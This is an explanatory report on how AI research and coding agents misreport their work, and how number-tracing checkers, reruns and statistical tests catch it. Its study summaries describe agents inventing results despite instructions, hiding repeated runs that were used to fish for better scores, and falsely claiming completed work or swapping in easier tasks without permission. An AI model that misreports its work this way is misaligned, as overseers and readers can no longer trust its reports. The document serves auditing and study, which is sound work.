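In one typical failure, the agent reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when its logs showed 320. Another agent reported ten random seeds but had run nine. Others described an "identical schedule" for conditions that had different schedules, or a model term that the final simulation never applied. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that "fabrication" is the wrong word for most of these failures, and their hand-labelled sample of numbers, covered in the next section, supports that conclusion.

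These errors all count equally in the total, but their consequences differ. An average over nine seeds will usually be close to an average over ten. But if a term is missing from the model, the simulation may have tested something other than what the paper describes, in which case every number from it is misattributed. Someone who finds a mismatch should therefore check which conclusions depend on the wrong detail before deciding how much of the report to discard.

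After adjusting for the agent and the problem, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that longer runs did not have detectably lower integrity scores. Submissions that passed the integrity check did come from shorter runs, with a median length of 2.3 hours compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the slower agents were also the less reliable ones.

### How much the rate depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work or that of other OpenAI models. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, regrade 30 of the submissions. It used the same instructions, checklists and grading code, but ran in different software and had different access to files.

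GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of the 30 submissions on integrity, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. They agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude Opus 5.5 alone passed seven and GPT-6 Astra alone passed one. On single integrity items they agreed 81% of the time, but most items pass, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.38.

If Claude Opus 5.5 graded all 135 submissions as it graded these 30, the failure rate would drop from 84% under GPT-6 Astra to about 62%. This projection is rough because it depends mainly on how Claude Opus 5.5 graded the 24 submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed.

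The evidence on whether judges favour agents from their own company is mixed. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the OpenAI judge, the share of failed items fell from 16.7% to 8.1% for Anthropic's agents, from 27.6% to 23.9% for the open-weight agents and from 3.5% to 1.3% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's agents gained the most in percentage points, but with so few submissions the difference between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Both judges failed the smallest share of items from OpenAI's agents, so those agents' lead in this sample does not depend on an OpenAI judge.

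GPT-6 Astra's integrity verdict varied between its four gradings for only 11 of the 135 submissions, so running the same judge again would not have exposed this disagreement, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the opinions of scientists, who read agent-written papers and criticised them. The judge agreed with 83% of the criticisms about major weaknesses that the checklists covered. The scientists answered questions about each paper's goal, weaknesses and quality, but none specifically about integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not settle the items on which the two judges disagreed, so neither study can show which judge's pass rate is closer to the truth.

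### Invented results in 2025

Earlier studies found wholly invented results more often. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and gave ten of them to Claude Code, a coding agent that then ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model long superseded. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment it was supposed to run.

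The logs show that when the agent's code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent generated plausible results instead of reporting the problem. It did this even when it had been explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to prioritize output that looked complete. This explanation fits the logs, but they did not test it.

The result, often quoted as 80%, is eight out of ten tasks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers picked the tasks by hand as suitable for experiments, and most were about the trustworthiness of AI systems.

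Human reviewers caught some of the invented results by reading the papers. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 on a test where it should score about 0.5. The automated judge, which could also read the code and logs, caught more. A reader who has only the paper can spot an implausible number but can't tell a plausible invented number from a real one. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone, and adds a review with access to the files the agent produced.

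Chen and colleagues also looked for four kinds of fault in papers from two complete research systems, their own MLR-Agent and AI Scientist V2. Each system faked experimental results in more than half of the ten tasks, and in more than half it described methods it had not implemented. Nearly every AI Scientist V2 paper had both faults. Half of the MLR-Agent papers cited references that do not exist. People confirmed these cases but reviewed only what two language models had flagged, so the counts omit any faults both models missed.

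The Tokyo company Sakana announced the original AI Scientist in autumn 2024. Sakana said that, after some initial preparation, the system could run a whole research project without human intervention for about $15 a paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). According to a summary of their evaluation by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the system's papers contained hallucinated numerical results, and some experiments did not support the conclusions.

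MLR-Bench found invented results in eight cases out of ten, while *Into the Unknown* found hard-coded results in two of 135 submissions. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the two counts cover different things, so the gap does not necessarily mean that fabrication almost disappeared within about a year. An agent that writes a script to simulate data and reports the output as a real experiment has not hard-coded anything, but MLR-Bench would count the result as invented. Lee and colleagues also downloaded the code and data for each problem in advance, which removed some of the technical failures that had led the earlier agent to invent results.

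### Selective reporting

A report can mislead even when every number in it is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

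After struggling to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually give them a good score. Suppose a new method has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The average of ten runs will be close to the old score, but the best run will be about 1.5 points higher on average, so an agent that reports only that run will make the method appear to work.

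The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently.

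On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that the human researchers' method had made, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

A check that traces each number to a log could pass a report that gives only the agent's best run, because that run happened. The check also needs to cover how many runs the agent made and how it chose which to report. An automated judge that finds the reported run in the logs may not look for the runs the agent left out, which may be one reason why so few items in *Into the Unknown* failed for selective reporting.

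In another study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The people who wrote the original submissions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One reviewer made a similar complaint, according to R&D World, that the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices the agent made after seeing its data. This evidence shows that selective reporting happens, but two agents on one task and two papers in the other study are too few to estimate a rate.

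### False reports of finished work in coding

Coding agents can also claim to have done work they did not do, such as running a test. All nine agents in *Into the Unknown* wrote and ran code through software for coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex. They falsely claimed to have completed work in 68 of their 135 submissions. The rate ranged from 1 in 15 for GPT-6 Astra to 12 in 15 for Kimi K3.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see where agents went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. It took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or it accepted a result despite evidence against it.

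In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one setting, so four planned experiments never ran. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check that everything had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported "41/41" runs complete with nothing missing, and Fable 5 relied on that result in its later reviews.

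The same thing can happen in ordinary software work. A report that "all 41 tests passed" covers only the tests that ran, so it can be true even if the agent never wrote or scheduled a required test. A checker therefore needs a list of required tests made before the work began, and should compare it with the test program's output. The agent's summary can't substitute for either the list or the output.

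An agent that leaves work unfinished may still report it honestly. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement and either documented the shortfall or carried on with a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, missed its target for learning from less data and did worse than the older method on all three additional materials. It stopped trying to improve the method, but its paper reported these results, so a reader would know that it had failed the task. In 21 runs, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission. Such a change leads to a false claim if the report still describes the original plan.

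Some of the differences between agents may come from the software around them. Lee and colleagues restarted each agent up to five times, until it judged its own submission complete. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this completion check much more often failed to run for some of the Claude-based agents than for others, so those agents may have had fewer useful chances to find their mistakes.

The figure of 68 in 135 also applies to whole projects, with median run times of 1.3 to 19.5 hours depending on the agent, so it does not mean that any given "tests passed" message has a 50% chance of being false. If a report contains 50 statements about completed work, and each independently has a 1.4% chance of being false, the report has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false statement. A short coding task with a single test gives the agent far fewer chances to make a false statement.

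### Why these rates cannot be pooled

Adding the 114 failures in 135 from *Into the Unknown* to the 8 in 10 from MLR-Bench gives 122 in 145, or 84%, but this is not a firmer estimate because the two count different kinds of failure. A paper fails in *Into the Unknown* if it breaks any one of about 18 rules, while the MLR-Bench figure counts only results from synthetic or placeholder data. The evaluation of Kosmos counted individual statements, and a report with dozens of statements, most of them accurate, could still fail a rule that allows no errors.

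The failure rate depends as much on the choice of agents as on the definition. The 84% is an average over nine agents whose rates differ widely. The rate is 53% (24 of 45) for the three agents that passed at least once, and 27% (4 of 15) for GPT-6 Astra alone. The 135 submissions also cover only 15 problems, so they contain less independent information than 135 papers on separate topics would.

Checkers have also changed between studies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors automated checkers find in policy evaluation papers. In July 2026 the best checker found 99% of errors in tests with a single error, while the first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. If 80% of papers were faulty and each faulty paper had one error, a checker that finds 30% of errors would flag only 24% of the papers. Published failure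 rates could therefore rise because checkers improved, even if agents had not become less reliable.

Someone who needs to know how often a particular agent reports unsupported results should audit a random sample of its reports on the kind of work it will do, with the same checklist and judge throughout. Small audits give imprecise estimates. If 20 reports all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

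## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

An audit of an agent's report has to establish which run each number came from. Finding the value through a quick search of the agent's files is weak evidence that it came from the right run. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this on agent-written papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, the search found a match for 87 to 95% of the numbers that a human annotator could not trace to the right source.

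An agent's runs leave thousands of numbers behind, so most wrong values will match one of them by chance. To measure this, researchers shifted each of 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in its last decimal place, for example from 0.8749 to 0.8756. About 87% of the altered values still appeared in the files. An auditor therefore needs a record of which run or document produced each number.

### Misattributed and missing numbers

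Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. The annotators saw each number in context, along with the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Numbers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 | a result entry gives this value for the quantity the paper describes |
| Wrong source | 47 | the value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic |
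| Not found | 6 | no entry in the available files supports the value |
| Not a claim | 45 | the number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 (89%) exist in the files but belong to something else. The researchers drew about 40% of the sample from numbers that their automatic checker had certified, so the sample was not random. Weighting the labels to correct for this lowers the share to 81%. The other six numbers are missing from the files but not necessarily fabricated. Some come from earlier literature, and the agent may have computed others while writing without saving them.

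The misattributed numbers fall into a few recurring patterns.

| Error | What the paper reports | What the value is in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | a relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | a standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | the fidelity of the baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | a mean error over three random seeds | the error for one seed |
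| Wrong condition | an error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | the error of a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | an overhead multiplier of 1.57 | a step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | an encoder result of 0.1000 | a value in the training configuration |

The count of 47 is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks. If 87% of deliberately wrong values match something in the files, an agent that invented all 53 numbers would have matched about 46 of them by chance. The 1.57 seconds in a timing log may be such a coincidence. Where the matches fall is more convincing evidence. Chance matches would often fall on timers and training logs, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few of those. Most of the values belonged to a quantity closely related to the one in the paper.

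Both annotators were authors of the study. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, kappa was 0.75. When the same annotator later relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The sample may therefore understate misattribution.

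### How the checker reaches a verdict

Tools such as statcheck and GRIM test whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with each other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker compares the numbers with the agent's files instead. It uses no language model, so the same files always produce the same result.

The checker first extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, then keeps those with at least two significant digits. In the invented sentence about the alert threshold, it would check 0.85 and 32% but skip the p-value limit of 0.01. It also skips plain whole numbers, so it can't detect that a paper claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine. For each number it stores the surrounding 160 characters. If the number is in a table, it stores the row label, column header and caption.

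Next, the checker indexes the values in result files, such as logs and tables of output, together with the words that label them. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also excludes bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because summary figures rarely come from them.

A reported value v with d decimal places matches a value u in the files if u rounds to v:

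|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. It then scores each match by the words that the number's context shares with the label of the entry:

score = shared / √(all × claim)

Here "shared" is the number of distinct content words that appear in both the context around the reported value and the entry's label, "all" is the number that appear in either, and "claim" is the number in the context. Suppose the context has ten content words and the label has four, three of which also appear in the context. The score is 3/√(11 × 10), or about 0.29. A log line with 40 content words that shares the same three would score about 0.14. Long labels score lower by design, because they overlap with almost any sentence.

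A high score can still arise by chance if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore makes ten decoys by moving the reported value up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place, and scores them in the same way. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. A certified number must outscore all ten decoys, because p is 1/11 (about 0.09) if no decoy does as well but 2/11 (about 0.18) if a single decoy ties. The checker labels the remaining numbers "untraced" if they match nothing outside the bulk data, and "unattributed" if they match something but fail either test.

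One paper reports that an entropy "rises ... to 0.8749 bits". This number matches two entries. The better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which differs from the reported number by 0.00003, within the allowed 0.00005. It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy; the decoys' values range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the number, and the annotators also judged it traceable.

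Another paper reports an encoder result of 0.1000. A plain search would accept this value because it matches 24 entries. The checker leaves it unattributed because the best match, a setting in a training profile, scores 0.11, just below the threshold. The annotators confirmed that this match came from the wrong source, but a setting with a slightly more similar name could have passed.

### How far to trust the checker

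The checker certified 85 numbers in the labelled sample, and 78 of them were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval: 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the two thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels. On the eight papers they drew after finishing development, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The checker misses most traceable numbers. After weighting, it certified 34% of them in the later papers and 39% in a test portion of the earlier ones. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable (57% in the later papers and 72% in the earlier ones), so treating "not certified" as "unsupported" would be wrong more than half the time.

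Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the missed numbers. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, usually because one sentence reported several numbers. In 18 cases, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or a vaguely labeled entry. The other six came from dense grids of similar results, where a decoy matched as well as the true value.

The word score provides most of the protection against misattribution. On its own, it has the same 92% precision as the full checker and finds 95 of the 158 traceable numbers in the sample, compared with 78 for the full checker. The decoy test mainly protects against invented numbers, cutting the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%. Someone who trusts the agent not to invent results could drop the decoy test and certify more numbers.

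Exact words matter because labels such as "rel_l2_std" are abbreviations, and "std" marks the number as a standard deviation rather than a mean. When the researchers replaced word matching with a model that compares meanings, tuned to the same precision, the method certified 21 numbers instead of 57.

The researchers then ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had done well with the benchmark's judge. The checker certified 14% of the numbers in its papers, although 99% of them appear somewhere in its files.

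Part of the gap reflects how easily the checker can read each agent's files. A checker that finds only a third of traceable numbers can't certify 76% of any agent's numbers at this precision, so it must miss a smaller share of Astra's, perhaps because Astra labels its results more clearly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in traceability, because in the labelled sample the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. But their sampling plan took a similar share of certified numbers from each paper, so this comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

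### Adding a language model as a second check

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide, context and candidate entries as the annotators. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, all of them misattributed, while the checker certified seven.

The two make different mistakes. Subtracting the published totals for the 129 results that played no part in tuning gives the following breakdown.

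| Checker | Model | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| certified | accepted | 52 | 51 |
| certified | rejected | 5 | 0 |
| not certified | accepted | 50 | 40 |
| not certified | rejected | 22 | 3 |

When both the checker and the model accept a number, there is good reason to rely on it, provided the experiment was sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. There is also reason to run the model on the certified numbers, since all five that it rejected in the table were untraceable. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the extra check adds little work.

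A person should trace the numbers on which the two checks disagree, starting with those that support the report's main conclusions. If both checks reject a number, the person should ask whoever ran the agent about it, because the right file may be missing. Both checks would probably accept only about a fifth of the numbers in an ordinary paper, a smaller share than in the labelled sample, which contains more certified numbers than usual.

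### Correcting a count for the verifier's errors

Someone comparing agents may need only the share of traceable numbers in a batch of reports, without knowing which ones they are. The share a verifier accepts is a biased estimate, because it includes untraceable numbers and leaves out some traceable ones. Let a be the share of traceable numbers the verifier accepts, b the share of untraceable numbers it accepts, and θ the true traceable share. The share it accepts overall is

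p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade text. For the model verifier, a is 0.95 and b is 19/53, or about 0.36. If it accepts 80% of the numbers in a batch, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.36) / (0.95 − 0.36), or about 75%. This matches the true share in the labelled sample, where 158 of 211 results were traceable, but the match doesn't test the method because the error rates come from the same sample.

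With these error rates, the raw count is too high whenever fewer than about 88% of the numbers are traceable. If half the numbers in a batch were traceable, the measured share would be 65%, and if none were, it would be 36%.

The correction assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same in the new batch. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues show, the share of traceable numbers may differ between the labelled sample and the new batch, which would bias several other correction methods. But if another agent labels its files less clearly, a and b may both change, and the estimate will be wrong.

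The error rates must also come from a representative sample of traceable and untraceable numbers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not sample at random. They deliberately included many numbers that their checker had certified, which inflated its error rate on untraceable numbers. The checker certified 7 of the 53 untraceable numbers, or 13%, but only 8% of all the numbers in Claude Fable 5's papers. Putting those figures into the formula gives a negative share of traceable numbers.

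This sampling probably affects the model's error rate less. Among the 129 results, the model accepted one of the six untraceable numbers that the checker had certified and 10 of the 29 that the checker had not, so a sample with fewer certified numbers would give a similar rate. The 18 papers still come from a single benchmark, which limits how far either rate generalizes.

Some verifiers are too inaccurate for the correction to work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when a and b are close. If they differ by only 0.1, an error of two percentage points in the accepted share moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a verifier that flagged no faults in one batch, so the formula had nothing to correct. The error rates must also use the same unit as the count, so an error rate per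 paper can't correct a count of individual numbers.

The uncertainty of the estimate depends on both samples. With n new numbers, m₁ labelled traceable numbers and m₀ labelled untraceable ones, its approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

For 200 new numbers, of which the model accepts 160, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 86%. Even with unlimited new numbers, the interval would extend about seven points either way, because the labelled sample is small. Both intervals assume that the numbers are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allows for mistakes shared within a paper by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single items.

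Lee, Zeng and colleagues also compare the correction with labelling a random sample of the new batch directly. With this verifier and a true share of 75%, 100 direct labels give a standard error of about 4.3 points. Using 100 labels to measure the verifier's error rates gives about 5.2 points, no matter how many numbers the verifier then grades. Direct labelling is therefore better for a single batch. The correction is more useful when suitable labels already exist, or when the verifier is considerably more accurate than this one.

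### What re-running the code can and cannot catch

A reported number can match its log even when the log is wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this with 74 small scientific programs. Each had a correct and a faulty version of its log, results file and short report. In 49 of the faulty versions, the three disagreed, for example because of a flipped sign or a value from another test. In the other 25, Dong had written the same false result into all three.

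A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent versions with no false alarms, but it missed all 25 consistent fabrications. It did much better than Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker because every number in these reports came with the name of its source file and an exact quote of the relevant passage, so the program didn't have to guess the source from shared words.

A language model that read the same material flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 correct versions, but eight of these flags pointed to real defects in how Dong had built the test. The programs were small enough to work through by hand, which a model could not do for a simulation that runs for hours.

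Rerunning the programs exposed 70 of the 74 faults. The other four changed results that were close to zero. Dong used a standard comparison that treats two such numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 0.00000001, so it can miss even a thousandfold change to a very small result. An auditor should choose a tolerance that suits the size of the result.

Reading the code without running it is less reliable. In another of Dong's experiments, a model read each scientific program eight times, and the program counted as flagged if any reading found a serious fault. The model flagged 88% of the defective programs, but also 69% of the correct ones. It objected to some programs because they solved only one step of a larger problem, which was all they were meant to do. When Dong reworded the task to name that step, the rates fell to 73% and 36%.

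A successful re-run shows that the code produces the number, but the code may not do what the paper describes. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 projects by an automated research system. The reported results were reproducible in 33 projects, but in eight of those the code contradicted the report. One fault was test data leaking into training, which inflates the score in the re-run just as it did in the original.

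Shen and colleagues' auditing system, ReAgent, compares the code with the report before running it, and this comparison caught seven of the eight. Across all 96 projects, it flagged 23 of the 28 with such a fault, but also 16 of the 68 without one.

A failure to reproduce a result is also ambiguous, because the materials needed to test it may be missing. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects and excluded 92, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. In one of the remaining projects, ReAgent obtained an image quality score of 30.66, while the report gave 32.24. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. ReAgent recorded the run as blocked, because the reported score couldn't be tested without the model.

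Time limits cause similar gaps. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had agents check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, with 30 minutes for each. Limited time or computing resources prevented full reproduction of 68. After human review, the organisers raised 20 problems with authors and eventually closed them all. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the problem after confirming that the authors had supplied missing code, without reproducing the full result.

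An audit may reproduce a number exactly by re-running only the last step. One paper came with a script that assembled a table from saved results, and with instructions for auditors to use it. All three audits given these instructions followed them. In a comparison without the instructions, one audit went back to the datasets and the code that had generated them. The recalculated table still matched, but the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

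The agents' judgments also varied between runs. When Dong, Zhang and Zheng ran the same audit of 39 results three times, the agents decided that 22, 25 and 21 of the results required action from the authors. A single clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a paper has no problems.

Agents that re-run code can report numbers they did not compute. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Claude Code and Codex on published studies. According to Dong, Zhang and Zheng's summary, giving the agents each study's paper slightly improved their overall accuracy, but they sometimes returned the paper's numbers when missing materials made reproduction impossible.

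An auditor can reduce this risk by withholding the reported results until the agent has produced its own. Experiment trackers record the settings and software of each run, which helps someone repeat it. But they don't establish that the report describes that run, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) have their agent reproduce a table by writing a program that a reader can inspect and run. Their system also checks whether the program calculates the values or copies them from numbers already stored with the paper.

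## Checking thresholds, test statistics and quoted figures

Readers often have a model's text but no run files to trace its numbers to. They can still check many of those numbers, and the right check depends on whether a correct value would come from a calculation, a document or a measurement.

In the alert example, anyone can calculate the 32% from two counts of false alarms. If an industry standard sets a limit on false alarms, anyone can look it up there. But someone had to count the false alarms, and reasoning can't supply that count. A model without the count may still write a number, because accuracy scoring rewards guesses. The reader should therefore ask where each part of a figure came from.

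### Calculated numbers

Language models can often calculate well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46. GLM 5.3 got 26.

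Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 has a 95% interval of about 90% to 99.6%. Astra at first seemed to have made several more errors, but the physicists then found mistakes in their own solutions. A disagreement between a model's calculation and a reference answer is a good reason to check both.

The problems were well posed and had verifiable answers, so the scores don't show how agents do on vaguer questions. Some of the agents' errors came from using the wrong formulas or inputs. In one problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and applied them to four dimensions. In another, Opus 5.5 used starting values from a related paper although the problem gave different ones. Redoing only the arithmetic would not have caught either mistake, so the formula and inputs need closer checking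 than the arithmetic.

These agents had hours to work and could test their answers with code. A percentage in a quick chat reply has not been tested this way, but a reader can recalculate it in seconds.

### Thresholds

"The alert threshold is 0.85" can mean that someone chose the value, that a standard requires it, or that someone tested it on data.

| Meaning | What to ask for | What remains open |
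|---|---|---|
| Someone chose 0.85 | the configuration file or the decision record | whether 0.85 works well |
| A standard requires 0.85 | the clause, the edition and the systems it covers | whether 0.85 works well on this system |
| Someone validated 0.85 | counts of detected faults, missed faults and false alarms | whether the result holds on other data |

If a team tests the threshold on 40 known faults and detects 36, the detection rate, or sensitivity, is 90%. With so few faults, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so the threshold could be missing more than one fault in five. If the team had detected 360 of 400, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would be about 87% to 93%. Readers need the counts as well as the rate to judge how precise the estimate is.

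The team also needs to test the threshold on readings without faults, since a threshold low enough to flag everything would detect all 40 faults. Even a fairly accurate threshold can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 readings have a fault, and the threshold detects 90% of the faults but flags 10% of the other readings. It will produce 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 8% of alerts will be correct.

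Finally, the test data must not be used to choose the threshold. If the team tried many thresholds on the same 40 faults and kept the best one, the 90% figure is probably too high.

Medicine is a useful field for testing models because it has many required values. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compared answers from ChatGPT and Gemini with a 2025 guideline on how long before regional anaesthesia patients should stop taking blood thinners.

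| Answer | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the guideline | 64% | 62% |
| Dangerous error, such as too short a time | 20% | 12% |
| Overcautious | 0% | 22% |
| Gave no specific time | 16% | 4% |

ChatGPT and Gemini matched the guideline almost equally often. Among answers that gave a specific time, ChatGPT was correct in 76% and Gemini in 65%. But all of ChatGPT's wrong times were too short, and following them could mean operating on a patient before the drug has cleared. A checker should therefore record the direction of errors as well as their frequency.

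Whether a dose is correct can depend on the reference used. *User Beware*, a case series on doses for patients with kidney impairment, compared six AI tools with the primary literature and with Lexicomp, a drug reference. Claude's doses matched the literature in 69.3% of cases but Lexicomp in only 27.7%. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, matched both most often (94.3% and 72.3%), and Gemini matched both least often (27.9% and 5.7%). A model's text should name the reference behind a dose, because references may recommend different doses.

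The recommended daily dose also varied when users repeated the same prompt, by 50% on average for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT. Asking again can expose an unreliable dose, as it can with other guesses.

Required values change over time, and a model may state one from an old edition of the guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) sorts such errors into types, including wrong thresholds, wrong doses, superseded advice, and answers that mix old and new guidance. The error in a mixed answer is easy to miss because part of the answer matches the current text. The checker should compare both the number and its conditions, such as the patient's age or kidney function, with the current edition.

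### Test statistics

Some reported statistics contradict each other, and a reader can show this without the data. The program statcheck, by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, looks for results in the standard format of psychology papers, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". The p-value is determined by the t-value, 2.20, and the degrees of freedom, 28, which depend on the sample size, so statcheck can recalculate it, allowing for rounding. In this example the p-value is about 0.04 for a two-sided test and 0.02 for a one-sided test, so at least one of the three reported numbers must be wrong.

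Statcheck can't show which number is wrong or whether anyone ran the test. If a model invents a t-value and then calculates the matching p-value, the result will pass.

The alert sentence gives no test statistic, so statcheck would skip it. But suppose the report says elsewhere that there were 50 false alarms in 1,000 readings before the change and 34 in 1,000 readings after it. The fall is 16/50, or 32%, as the sentence says. To check the p-value, a reader can use the standard test for a difference between two proportions:

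z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings, and p is the overall rate, 84/2,000 or 0.042. This gives z = 0.016/0.00897, or about 1.78, and a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. A common correction for small counts gives about 0.09 instead, and a one-sided test gives about 0.04. None of these p-values is below 0.01, so the sentence's p-value is wrong, though its percentage is right. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 56% fall to a 4% rise.

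With the same two rates, a p-value below 0.01 would require about 2,100 readings in each period. If the report gives only rates, the reader should ask how many readings there were. The calculation assumes the false alarms are independent. If one faulty sensor can set off a burst of them, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Another check, GRIM, tests whether a mean is arithmetically possible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised it for whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose a report gives a mean of 3.47 for 20 ratings. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 69/20 is 3.45 and 70/20 is 3.50, so the mean can't be 3.47.

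GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 ratings, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so a mean picked at random would fail about 80% of the time. With 60 ratings it would fail about 40% of the time, and with 100 or more it would always pass. The same check works on percentages. A detection rate of 91% on 40 faults is impossible, because 36 detections give 90% and 37 give 92.5%.

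A failed check doesn't prove that someone invented the mean. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 66/19 gives 3.47. If each person's score is the average of three ratings, 208/60 also gives 3.47. The next step is to ask how many people answered and how the writer calculated the scores. Passing the check is also only weak evidence that a mean is real, because a model that can run code can easily make invented numbers consistent.

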